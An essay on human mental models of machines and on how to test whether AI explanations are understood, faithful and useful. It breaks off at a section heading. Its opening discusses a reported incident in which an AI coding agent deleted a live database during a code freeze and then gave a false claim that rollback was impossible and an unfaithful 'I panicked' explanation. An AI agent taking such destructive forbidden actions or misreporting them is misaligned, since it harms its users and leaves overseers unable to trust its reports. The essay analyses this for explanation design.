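# Human mental models and the design of AI explanations

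## Mental models and the messages machines send

A mental model is a person's set of beliefs about how a system behaves and why. People form mental models of anything they use often enough, including thermostats, calculators, cars and, more recently, AI systems. They use these models to predict what a system will do, decide what to do with it, and interpret its messages. A message can be easy to read and still leave its reader with a false belief about how the machine reached its result, which is the main difficulty in designing AI explanations.

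An incident in July 2025 shows the difficulty on a small scale. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software-as-a-service business, was building an app with an AI agent from the company Replit. An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools over many steps, and this one could change live infrastructure as well as write code. The agent deleted a database during a code freeze, when the live system was not supposed to change. Fortune reported the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had seen empty database queries and then "I panicked instead of thinking," as quoted in Landymore's *AI-Powered Coding Assistant Deletes Company Database, Says Restoring It Is Impossible*. According to the agent's messages, a rollback (restoring the database to an earlier state) would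 not work. Landymore reports that Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back, while Fortune reports that he recovered it manually. Both accounts rely on Lemkin's posts, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion.

The claims about panic and rollback have different faults. Lemkin could understand the word "panic" at once, but nothing in either report shows that anything like panic took place in the software. The rollback claim was about the database, so Lemkin could test it, and it was false. If he had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

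Nobody can test the panic claim by pressing a button, but it suggests treating the agent like a panicking colleague, by calming it or giving it firmer orders. Masad instead announced fixes unrelated to panic. Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system, and build a planning-only mode in which users could work with the agent without risking live code.

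### What a mental model is

The idea goes back to Craik (1943), who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of the world in its head and tries out actions on the model first. In his account, a person translates outside events into symbols, derives new symbols from them, and translates the result back into an expectation about the world. One of his comparisons was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations so that its output rises and falls as the tide does. The machine and the tide share a pattern of relations only in certain respects, and Craik wrote that any working model is an analogy that must break down somewhere.

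Forty years later Norman, in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, applied the idea to everyday devices. He distinguished the target system, *t*, from the conceptual model of it, *C(t)*, which designers, teachers and engineers invent and which ought to be accurate, consistent and complete. The user's mental model, *M(t)*, is something else again. It grows out of use, it is usually wrong in technical detail, and it only has to work. (A psychologist who studies users ends up with *C(M(t))*, a model of a model.)

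The mental models Norman observed were incomplete and unstable, and people could "run" them in their heads only to a limited extent. People also confused similar devices. Those who had used several calculators pressed the CLEAR key repeatedly before each problem, even on machines that did not need clearing. A few extra keystrokes let them follow one rule for every calculator instead of remembering which ones needed clearing.

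A designer cannot give users *C(t)* directly. In Norman's later account, which the Interaction Design Foundation's *Mental models* reproduces, designers can communicate with users only through the "system image", the device as users encounter it, which users must interpret much as they would a text. A thermostat's system image is a dial and some numbers, all chosen by a designer. Much of a language model's system image is actual text, which the model generates during use and no designer reads before the user does.

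### How a picture changes what people infer

"Panicked" may be only a manner of speaking, just as people may say that electricity flows without thinking of water. In *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, Gentner and Gentner (1983) tested whether people reason with such analogies or only use them as vocabulary. If people reason with them, those who use different analogies should make different mistakes, in ways the analogies predict. Otherwise, they should all make the same inferences.

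The study used four small circuits. Two batteries in series drive more current than one, and two resistors in series let less through, as most people would guess. The parallel circuits are harder to predict. Two batteries side by side give the same current as one, and two resistors side by side give *more* current than one.

Picturing electricity as flowing water makes batteries easier to understand. A battery is like a reservoir, whose pressure depends on its height, so stacking two reservoirs doubles the pressure, while placing them side by side leaves it unchanged. But the same picture misleads people about resistors, which look like obstructions in a pipe, because two obstructions seem to block more flow than one however they are arranged. Picturing electricity as a moving crowd makes resistors easier to understand, because a resistor is like a gate in a barrier, and two gates side by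 side clearly let more people through. It helps less with batteries, since nothing in a crowd behaves much like one.

In the first experiment, 36 students who knew little physics answered questions about the circuits and then reported how they had pictured electricity. Only seven had used the water picture throughout and understood how reservoirs behave, and only eight had used the crowd picture throughout. Among these fifteen, as predicted, the water group did better on batteries and the crowd group did better on resistors. This is weak evidence, because Gentner and Gentner reported the result as significant at the 5% level with F(1,13) = 4.53, just under the usual cut-off of about 4.67 for a sample that size.

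In one quoted interview, a man thinking about pipes wrongly predicted that parallel resistors would reduce the current. The experimenter suggested he think of a crowd instead, and the man soon worked out that two gates would let twice as many people through.

In the second experiment, Gentner and Gentner taught each of 18 students one of three analogies for electric circuits: water reservoirs, water pumps, or mice running a course while a loudspeaker shouted encouragement. The mouse analogy helped with parallel resistors. In that group, 93% of answers put the current at least as high as with one resistor, compared with 63% in the two water groups combined, although this scoring also accepted the wrong answer "equal". Contrary to the prediction, the reservoir group did no better than the others on batteries. When Gentner and Gentner checked what these students knew about water, they found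 that many did not understand how reservoirs combine. So a comparison carries over the listener's mistaken beliefs about the familiar thing as well as the correct ones. The word "panicked", for example, brings in everything the reader believes about panic.

A wrong mental model may also work fairly well for the person who holds it. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed people in Michigan about their thermostats and found two theories of how they work. In the feedback theory, which engineers endorse, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off, and the furnace runs at a constant rate. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat comes out, as a tap controls water. A man whom Kempton calls Bill compared the thermostat to a gas pedal. He would turn the dial up high to warm a cold house quickly, except when his "Calvinist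 or Puritan feeling" made him think this was sinful.

Of the 12 people in Kempton's detailed interviews, two held the full valve theory and at least three held part of it. He also used a Welsh survey and an unpublished survey of American students to estimate that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least some of the theory. This estimate is a guess from small samples, as he more or less admits. *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, a later British study, again found distinct and inaccurate models of home heating.

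The valve theory is wrong about the mechanism but right about a good deal else. It predicts that a lower setting at night saves fuel, which is true. One informant's husband reasoned from the feedback theory that reheating the house would use up the savings, and he was mistaken, because he had no theory of how heat leaks out of a house to go with it. Kempton concluded that a theory good for designing thermostats need not be good for using them. (A wrong picture can cost far more elsewhere, as when a pilot misjudges which mode the autopilot is in.)

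Two other details in Kempton's paper matter for AI. People who held the *feedback* theory talked about the thermostat "feeling it is too cold", and Kempton summed up their metaphor as a little person working a switch. Theirs was the more accurate theory, so human terms do not always mislead people. The interviewer's questions had also briefly led Bill to a feedback theory, but seven months later he reported that he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old habits, which suggests that the effect of one good explanation may not last.

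### What people believe about AI systems

People also apply existing mental models to new AI products. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser, to look up a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Most thought of it as a search engine that summarises what it finds. Seymour and colleagues call this surprisingly close to the truth, since Copilot bases its answers on the results of a Bing search.

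Participants understood the details less well. They agreed that Copilot chose its results by popularity, but they defined popularity differently, as clicks, search rankings, how often a claim appeared across sources, or ratings from earlier users. Many expected the same question to get the same answer later if the sources had not changed. Participants often blamed their own wording for poor answers.

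The most troubling finding is that participants usually believed a factual claim if it had a link under it, and saw little need to open the link. One participant, asking about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, judged a link reliable because of its web address and the health-service body behind it. Prompted by the interviewer, the participant found that the page taught staff how to talk to people in distress, and that "thyme" was part of a mnemonic. Participants who wanted to check an answer tended to use a search engine, which would lead them to much the same sources Copilot had used. The sample was small, young and from one university, so the study can show what kinds of misconceptions exist but not how common they are. The version of Copilot that participants used also ran on GPT-4, a model several generations old by 2026.

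A rough search-engine picture leaves out much that a user needs to know. Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, tried to list what a good model of an AI agent should contain. Their agent, WordBot, played a guessing game in which it gave one-word hints to a hidden word. They ended up with these components:

- Global behaviour, or how the agent acts over a whole session. WordBot does not remember earlier rounds and rarely adjusts its hints after a wrong guess.
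- Knowledge distribution, or which subjects it handles well. Its hints are bad 35% of the time for places and 11% of the time for food.
- Local behaviour, or what lies behind a single output. Some hints are synonyms of the hidden word, and some, confusingly, are antonyms.

Reading a description of WordBot's design would not have told anyone how it would behave. It had access to a database that linked Paris to France, the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, but its hints for "paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant".

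Gero and colleagues first had 11 people play with WordBot while thinking aloud. Some of them justified hints that were bad, or took their own confusion as a sign that they were stupid. In a second study, 89 people played online and then answered questions about WordBot. Those who lost more often were more likely to believe that it remembered past games and learned from their wrong guesses. Playing ten rounds instead of five did not change how accurate people's answers were. The study doesn't show whether a better mental model helped people win or winning improved their mental model, but it does count against the idea that users will come to understand the system just by using it more.

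All three components would have helped Lemkin. He needed to know whether the agent would respect a freeze over a long session, whether it had reliable information about Replit's own rollback function, and what had led to the one command that deleted his data. The talk of panic relates only to the last question.

### Where the explanation comes from

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The software splits the text so far into tokens, and the model uses them to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers, even if Copilot's users expect the same one each time. In an agent, a surrounding program also runs some of the output as commands and adds the results to the text.

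No step in this loop compares a sentence like "I panicked" with a record of the calculation. The model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, in which people who have just wrecked something write sentences like that. The sentence may still be true, but the model would be likely to produce a fluent apology after a disaster whatever the cause, so the fluency is not evidence about the cause.

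It also matters when the model generated the explanation. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is text that a model generates before its final answer. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the trace can influence the answer, although researchers have found traces that omit something that influenced it. Many products instead show users a reasoning summary, a shortened and rewritten version of the trace that may omit or gloss over parts of it. A post-hoc explanation is generated after the answer or action, so it can't have influenced it. Lemkin received a post-hoc explanation. A trace from just before the deletion would have been better evidence, but neither Fortune nor Landymore mentions one.

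Any of these texts can be good in one way and useless in another. Legibility is how easily the intended reader can follow a message and say what it means. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reflects what produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

An explanation can be legible, faithful or plausible without being either of the others. Suppose a bank's program turns down a loan because of the applicant's postcode. A letter blaming the length of her surname would be legible, because she could follow it, but it would be untrue and she would not believe it. A printout of every multiplication between her form and the refusal would be entirely faithful, but she could not follow it or find anything in it that looked like a reason. Two pages of credit-risk formulas that the program never used would be plausible, because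 they would look like experts' work and convince her, even though she could not understand a single line.

The message about panic was legible, and no doubt plausible to many who read it. Nobody has shown that it was faithful.

People who design and study AI explanations hold roughly four competing views on how machines should explain themselves. The first is that machines should use the terms people already use to explain each other, such as beliefs, goals and reasons, because people can immediately understand those terms and make predictions with them. The second is that no message should present a machine's output as human-like reasoning, because readers will draw false conclusions from the resemblance. The third, more practical view is that an explanation is worth giving if it helps a person check whether the answer is right, regardless of how the machine reached it. The fourth is that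 designers should accept how people already read these messages and change the machine, or the vocabulary, until the plain reading is true.

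## How to test whether a message has been understood

All four views depend on claims about readers. People who want an agent to talk about its goals and reasons expect users to predict it better as a result, and people who want to ban such talk expect users to predict it worse. Experiments can help decide between them, but "the user understood the message" may be an answer to any of these questions:

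- Did the reader get the intended meaning?
- Is that meaning true of the machine?
- Does the reader act better for having read it?

Whether someone understood a message is a separate question from whether it was true or whether they responded correctly. Lemkin understood the agent's claim about the rollback, but the claim was false. A driver who mistakes the oil-pressure light for a temperature warning has misread it, but still does the right thing by stopping the car.

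### Why asking people is not enough

The easiest test is to ask readers how well they understood, usually on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil showed in 2002 how much such ratings can differ from what people know. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same effect, describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step causal accounts of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

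People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Mills and Keil (2004) later studied it in schoolchildren in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*.

Part of the trouble is that the question is ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" That person wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. Similarly, people who say they understand an AI assistant may mean only that they can use it. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* offers the reasonable conjecture that easy answers from search engines and AI will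 make the problem worse, because people count what they can look up as something they know.

People's ratings of their own understanding can also hide differences that a simple test reveals. In the international survey *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change*, over 70% of respondents said they could explain climate change, and over 70% said the same of healthy nutrition. But when asked to pick the correct definition and explanation from short lists, at least 63% chose correctly for nutrition and only 41% for climate change. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with AI explanations in *See What I Mean?*. Their 455 participants judged heat maps showing which parts of a photograph had influenced an image classifier, and were right 51% of the time, with an average confidence of 73%.

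*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people reading AI explanations have the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants played private lenders on a website where a program predicted each borrower's risk of default. The explanation was a table of 16 loan requests. Red cells marked facts that raised the predicted risk, blue cells marked facts that lowered it, and stronger colour meant a larger effect. The effect sizes came from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a prediction among its inputs. In the online version, 107 people rated their understanding five times.

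| Stage | Mean rating, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the program worked | 4.61 |
| After taking an eight-question test | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

Participants answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing. Neither writing an explanation nor taking the test significantly changed how they rated their own understanding, although writing had lowered the ratings of Rozenblit and Keil's participants. They lowered their ratings only after seeing their scores. In a second version, a moderator supervised 40 people over video, and writing did lower their ratings, from 4.60 to 3.95. They also spent longer writing, about 11 minutes compared with 7 in the first version.

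If readers rate their understanding of a message lower after explaining it, a tester can't tell how much of the drop comes from what they had missed in the message, because part of it reflects a general loss of confidence. In the first experiment in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one of them and rated all six again. Their ratings also fell for the devices they had not explained.

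Ratings may even favour the worse of two designs. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people judged from photographs whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on a plate of food. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time, and explained it either by showing four photographs of similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. The 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients (3.68 against 3.44 out of 5), and 63% preferred it. But when the advice was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the photographs and only 48% of the time with the lists. When the advice was right, they did about equally well with the photographs (78%) and the lists (81%).

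Another 183 people did a proxy task, an artificial exercise that researchers often use as a cheap substitute for the real one. They saw the true fat content and had to predict the AI's decision from its explanation. Unlike the earlier participants, most of them (62%) preferred the photographs, but they were 64% accurate with either kind of explanation. A design team that ran only the proxy task would have found no difference in performance. It might still have picked the better design, the photographs, but only by luck, because people happened to prefer them.

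Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from effort. People asked to predict the AI's decision from its explanation have to read the explanation, but people making their own decision can skip it. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the photographs, as the proxy group had. Talking may have made them pay more attention. But they were also mostly graduate students, while the online participants came from a crowd-work site, and this may also explain the result.

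Some evidence supports the other side. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) had 286 people answer multiple-choice questions with a virtual agent's help, under one of seven kinds of explanation or none. People who rated the agent as more explainable also scored higher (p = 0.01). But participants saw the correct answer and their running total after every question and rated the agent at the end, so some may have based their ratings on their scores. Chromik's online participants lowered their ratings by a full point after learning their scores.

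### Asking readers to say it back

Doctors and nurses have long known that patients say yes when asked whether they understand, even when they don't. In teach-back, the clinician asks the patient to say in his own words which pills he will take and when, and what would make him call. If he gets it wrong, the clinician explains again in different words and asks again. By convention, a wrong answer is treated as a fault in the explanation, so the patient has less reason to pretend he understands.

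The same method would work for an agent's report on its work. A tester takes the report away and asks the reader what the agent did, what it left undone and what the reader will do next. The last question matters because a person can repeat "migration complete, tests skipped" word for word and then release the code anyway.

Air traffic control uses a stricter but narrower check called readback. The pilot repeats the altitude, heading or runway in an instruction, and the controller corrects any mistakes. This catches misheard words but is much less effective at catching misunderstandings, since a pilot can repeat an instruction perfectly without seeing that it makes no sense. Some software similarly makes people type the name of a database before they delete it. This shows that the user can copy the name, but she may still be wrong about what the database contains.

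Standards for safety symbols add a way to score the answers. In the comprehension test of ISO 9186, an international standard for graphical symbols, people see a symbol, learn where they would come across it and say what they think it means. Judges then sort the answers, counting those that are the opposite of the intended meaning separately from other wrong answers. The American standard ANSI Z535.3 sets a minimum share of correct answers and a limit on critical confusions, in which people understand a message as the opposite of what it means or misunderstand it in another way that leads to harm.

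An average comprehension score counts harmless and dangerous misreadings equally. Suppose a drug that causes birth defects carries a picture of a pregnant woman with a line through it. A woman who thinks the picture means "not for women" has misread it harmlessly if she avoids the drug, but one who thinks it means "prevents pregnancy" may take it as a contraceptive. AI messages can also be misread dangerously. If an agent reports "no problems found" because its security scan failed to start, a reader may wrongly believe that the scan ran and passed.

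All these tests begin with a finished message. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2002), in *Risk Communication*, start earlier, with what the audience already believes. Their mental models approach goes roughly like this:

1. Experts draw a diagram of the hazard, with arrows to show which factors affect which.
2. Interviewers ask lay people open questions about the hazard and let them talk, so as not to put the experts' ideas into their heads.
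3. Researchers compare the interviews with the diagram, looking for missing links, false beliefs and true beliefs that have no bearing on the decision. A questionnaire then shows how common each one is.
4. They draft a message aimed at the gaps that matter.
5. They test the draft on readers, revise it and test it again.

One of their cases was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Radon decays within days, so a house is soon safe once its owner stops more from coming in. But some people believed that radon contaminates a house permanently, as they imagined radioactive waste would, which would leave little point in testing for it. If a leaflet said, accurately, that radon is radioactive and causes lung cancer, these people would pass a comprehension test on it and still believe the contamination is permanent, perhaps more strongly than before. Questions about only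 what the leaflet says would not reveal that belief.

Experts can draw a diagram of how an AI system works in general, and Gero's list of what WordBot's players needed to know is a small one. But the radon diagram was possible because the physics was settled, and nobody can draw a comparable diagram of why a large language model gave one particular answer. So researchers usually test whether a reader's mental model fits the system by comparing the reader's predictions with what the system does.

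### Predicting what the machine will do

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a system's outputs after reading its explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed testing it by forward simulation, in which people see an input and an explanation and say what the system will output. The explanation's contribution is the difference between two accuracies:

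gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The subtraction matters because people can predict a good deal without help. Chromik's participants answered eight questions. In six they chose which of five ranges a predicted risk would fall in, and in two they picked the highest or lowest of three risks. Guessing would give 6/5 + 2/3, or just under 1.9 correct answers on average. The participants averaged 2.66, but they took no test before reading the explanations, so we don't know how much of the difference came from the explanations.

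Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the test in four stages. Participants studied examples of a model's inputs and outputs, and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They studied examples again with explanations added, and then predicted again with the explanations out of sight. (A study of chess grandmasters learning from the program AlphaZero used a similar before-and-after design.)

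Hiding the explanations during the final test stops participants from using them to guess the model's answers. If a model labels film reviews as positive or negative and explains one label with "the reviewer loved the acting", anyone can guess the label without learning anything about the model. Hase and Bansal also balanced the test items between cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. Otherwise, participants could have scored well by working out the correct answers themselves and assuming that the model would agree.

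"Evaluating Explainable AI: Which Algorithmic Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?" (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five kinds of explanation on text and tables of data. Most gave no clear benefit. One exception, on tables, was LIME, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones had helped them.

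Even a well-designed test can mislead if its result is a single average. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) had 124 people with no training in AI watch an agent play a simple strategy game it had learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error for points). At each of 14 decisions, the agent chose which object on the map its tank would attack. Participants clicked on the object they expected it to choose and gave their reasons before seeing its choice and any explanation their group received.

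There were four groups. One saw saliency maps, which are heat maps of the features that most affected the agent's calculations. Another saw bars showing how many points the agent's networks predicted from each possible action, broken down by type, such as points for damaging an enemy fort. A third group saw both, and the fourth saw neither.

At the end, all participants described how the agent worked, and the group with both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the group with none. But at the 6th, 9th and 11th decisions, the group with both explanations predicted the agent's choices worst of the four groups, and the group with none predicted them best. At the 6th decision, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health. A participant with both explanations predicted wrongly after trying to weigh the tank's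 own health, which objects were friends or enemies, and a supposed preference for healthier targets.

The bars did help elsewhere. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, which surprised most people, and the two groups with bars did better on all three maps where this came up. The agent's estimates also included heavy penalties for damaging its own side, even when the action was an attack on an enemy. Only eight of the 124 people showed any sign of noticing this, and all eight had seen the bars. Anderson and colleagues point out that pooling the 14 decisions would have cancelled out these differences.

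Three decisions out of 14 are weak evidence that more explanation can hurt. If only luck separated the groups, "both" would rank last and "neither" first at about one decision in twelve, or about once in the whole game. The written reasons make the result more believable, because they show some people who had seen everything trying to weigh too many factors.

An invented example shows the problem with averages more clearly. Suppose an agent explains its actions the way a careful colleague would, and a tester writes 100 prediction items. The agent behaves as a person would in 80 of them but not in the other 20, perhaps because it has lost track of an instruction that no colleague would forget. The correct predictions are as follows.

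| Invented items | Correct without the explanation | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| 80 where the agent behaves as a person would | 62 | 73 |
| 20 where it does not | 8 | 5 |
| All 100 | 70 | 78 |

Overall accuracy has risen by 8 points, but accuracy on the 20 unusual items has dropped from 40% to 25%. Reporting only the total would make the explanation look like a success. The explanation has encouraged readers to expect the agent to act like a person, which helps them only when it does.

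Whether the explanation is worth giving depends on how harmful the errors are. It prevents 11 errors on the ordinary items and causes three on the unusual ones, so it does more harm than good if an error on an unusual item is more than 11/3, or about 3.7, times as harmful as one on an ordinary item. A wrong guess about whether an agent will respect a code freeze could easily be that harmful.

The total also depends on which items the tester chooses. If there were equal numbers of both kinds and the success rates on each kind stayed the same, the gain of 8 points would become a loss of about half a point. Reporting the two kinds separately avoids this problem if there are enough unusual items. With only 20 of them and a single reader, a fall from eight to five might be due to chance.

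Something similar happened in Buçinca's real task. Overall accuracy was about the same for both explanations, and a difference appeared only when the AI was wrong.

Choosing the right items is therefore much of the work. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, choose them by following up what the explanation implies. Suppose a language model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" as well. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. Chen and colleagues call this property counterfactual simulatability, and measure it in two ways. For each explanation they collect related questions, keep the ones where the explanation lets a reader infer the model's answer, and calculate:

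precision = share of the inferred answers that match the model's actual answers

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

An explanation needs both precision and generality to be of much use. If "all birds can fly" leads a reader to expect a model to say that sparrows, gulls, penguins and ostriches can fly, but the model says so only for sparrows and gulls, the explanation's precision is 50%. "Eagles have strong wings" might be more precise because it supports hardly any predictions except about eagles, but its generality would be low for the same reason.

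Precision measures how well an explanation matches the model's own behaviour, whether or not the explanation is true. If a model wrongly answered that penguins can fly, "all birds can fly" would be a more precise explanation of its behaviour than if it had answered correctly. Chen and colleagues tested models including GPT-4 on multi-step reasoning questions and on judging which of two responses is better. They found that precision was low and did not correlate with plausibility, so training a model to produce explanations that people approve of will not necessarily make them more precise.

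Good predictions don't guarantee an accurate picture of the mechanism. Kempton's valve theorists would correctly answer a question about turning the heat down at night. A simulation test would reveal their mistake only if it included a question about whether a higher setting warms a cold house faster.

### Whether people act better

A reader who can predict what a machine will do may still use it badly, so some researchers measure what people do with its answers. Most of the usual measures are based on how often people accept the machine's answer when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong. Buçinca's accuracy figures give both rates, because anyone who answers a yes-or-no question wrongly after wrong advice has agreed with that advice.

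| Measure | What it counts | Photographs | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Share of wrong answers that people accept | 37% | 52% |
| Under-reliance | Share of right answers that people reject | 22% | 19% |
| False trust | Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 14% | 18% |
| Discrimination | Acceptance of right answers minus acceptance of wrong ones | 41 points | 29 points |

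A test has to measure both over-reliance and under-reliance, because people can avoid either one without considering the machine's answers. They can avoid over-reliance by rejecting every answer, or under-reliance by accepting every answer.

False trust is close to what a user would most like to know, which is how often an answer that looked right to her is wrong. But it depends heavily on the AI's accuracy. If Buçinca's AI had been right 95% of the time instead of 75%, and people had reacted to its right and wrong advice exactly as before, false trust with the ingredient lists would have fallen from 18% to about 3%, even though people would still have accepted 52% of the wrong advice. So if false trust falls after a company improves its model, the explanations may not have contributed to the drop.

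Discrimination does not have this fault. It measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, but not how cautious they are. A person who accepts 99% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones scores 29 points, as does one who accepts 30% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. The first would be dangerous in charge of a database, and the second would get very little help from the machine.

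None of these measures shows where the skill came from. People who know that cream cheese is fatty can reject bad advice about a cheesecake without reading an explanation, so the tester needs a comparison group that gets the advice alone. In Buçinca's study, that group was right 68% of the time, compared with 74% for people who also saw explanations and 46% for people with no AI. People who ignore the advice on a yes-or-no question will also often match it by coincidence. The tester could find out whether the advice changed people's answers by asking for their own answers first, but this also makes them think harder, so they would read more carefully than most products' users do.

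### Language models as stand-in readers

Tests with people are slow and expensive, and a company may reword its messages every week. A language model could instead read each message and answer the questions a participant would. Researchers already use models for parts of this work. Chen and colleagues used language models to generate their related questions. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had a trained model take the reader's place and predict another model's outputs with and without explanations.

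Their method also accounts for explanations that give the answer away. They check whether the reader model can get the output from the explanation alone and sort the cases into two groups accordingly. They then calculate the gain within each group and average the two with equal weight, so that giveaway explanations cannot dominate the score, however many there are. They also compared the reader model with human readers in two experiments. Such comparisons are too rare. Silva and colleagues complained in 2022 that nobody had thoroughly validated automatic measures of explanation quality against people.

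A model reading on a tester's instructions is like Buçinca's proxy group, who had to attend to the explanation because their task was only about the explanation. It won't skip a list of ingredients to save effort, as a person might. A crowded display may confuse it, but there is no reason to think it will get confused in the same places as Anderson's participants.

A language model used as the test reader may predict another language model's outputs well for reasons unrelated to the explanation, because the two can have similar training and tendencies. Testing the reader without the explanation shows how large this advantage is, but a reader that already predicts most of the outputs has little room to improve.

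Ordinary users' false beliefs are harder to supply to a model, because a tester has to know about them first. A tester can tell a model to answer as a householder who thinks a thermostat works like a tap only because Kempton's interviews found people who believed this. The same goes for the Copilot users who took the presence of a link as proof, and for whatever mistaken ideas people now hold about agents.

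To find out whether a model can replace readers for a given kind of message, designers need to give the same items to the model and to a sample of people. They have to compare which items each gets wrong and what wrong answers they give, because total scores can match even when the errors differ. In the invented example above, a model could also score 78 by getting all 20 unusual items right and missing 22 ordinary ones, and its results would not reveal the mistake that people make. Until someone has made this comparison for the kind of message in question, a model reader is useful mainly for early drafts. If it misreads a warning as its opposite, the designer can look at the wording again before paying anyone to read it.

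## The case for explaining machines in terms people already use

In Kempton's study, people with the more accurate theory of their thermostats talked about the thermostat "feeling it is too cold". Supporters of the first of the four views want machines to use this kind of language on purpose. An agent would report what it was trying to do, what information it relied on and why it chose one action over another.

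### Beliefs and goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this kind of description in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. People who take the physical stance work from its materials and the laws of physics. Those who take the design stance assume that it will do what its maker built it to do, as when they trust an alarm clock to ring at seven without looking inside it. Those who take the intentional stance treat it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given the information it has received, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then they predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

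One of Dennett's examples was a chess computer. A decent player can often guess its next move by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win, especially when there is only one good move. The player usually hasn't read the computer's code, and can't calculate the move from the voltages in its circuits.

Dennett also saw that this works too easily. You can say that a lectern wants to stay in the middle of the lecture hall and believes it is already there, and you will correctly predict that it stays put. But you would have predicted that anyway. Talk of beliefs and wants is worth having only where it lets people predict things they otherwise couldn't, or could only with far more work. (Dennett went further and held that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs. A designer can use the language without agreeing.)

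This makes the first view testable, because the gain in simulatability measures almost exactly what Dennett asked for. It also shows where the view would fail. A player who thinks WordBot wants to help him guess the word will expect it to change its approach after a wrong guess, but WordBot rarely does.

### Reasons and causes

In *How the Mind Explains Behavior* (2004), the psychologist Bertram Malle described how people explain each other's behaviour. People first judge whether someone acted intentionally. If he didn't, they cite causes, as when a man slips because the step is icy. If he did, they mostly cite his reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires that led him to act, as when a man takes the stairs because he thinks the lift is broken. They sometimes also mention what led to those reasons, which Malle called their causal history, such as a strict upbringing, or what made the action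 possible, such as having a key.

On Malle's account, "I panicked instead of thinking" is a poor explanation even for those who want agents to talk like people. It treats the deletion of Lemkin's database as unintentional and gives no belief or goal that he could check. If the agent had instead reported that it took the empty query results to mean the database held nothing worth keeping, Lemkin could have compared that with the log and asked what else the agent would treat as empty. But the agent would also have to have acted on that reason, and a post-hoc explanation can't guarantee that it did.

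De Graaf and Malle applied this account to machines in *How People Explain Action (and Autonomous Intelligent Systems Should Too)* (2017). They argued that people will treat autonomous systems as intentional agents, and so will expect the same kind of explanations they get from each other and interpret them in the same way. They concluded that designers should build systems that can give reasons for what they do. Their argument depends on a prediction about users, which at the time was based mostly on research into how people explain human behavior.

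Malle's work also features in Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review that did much to bring social science into the field. Miller concluded that people want explanations to be contrastive, selective and social. A woman whose bank refuses her a loan wants to know why it refused her rather than approving her, as it did her neighbour. She wants to hear the one or two causes that made the difference, out of the hundreds that contributed. She also wants the explanation to come from someone who considers what she already knows and will answer her next question.

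### How people explain a self-driving car

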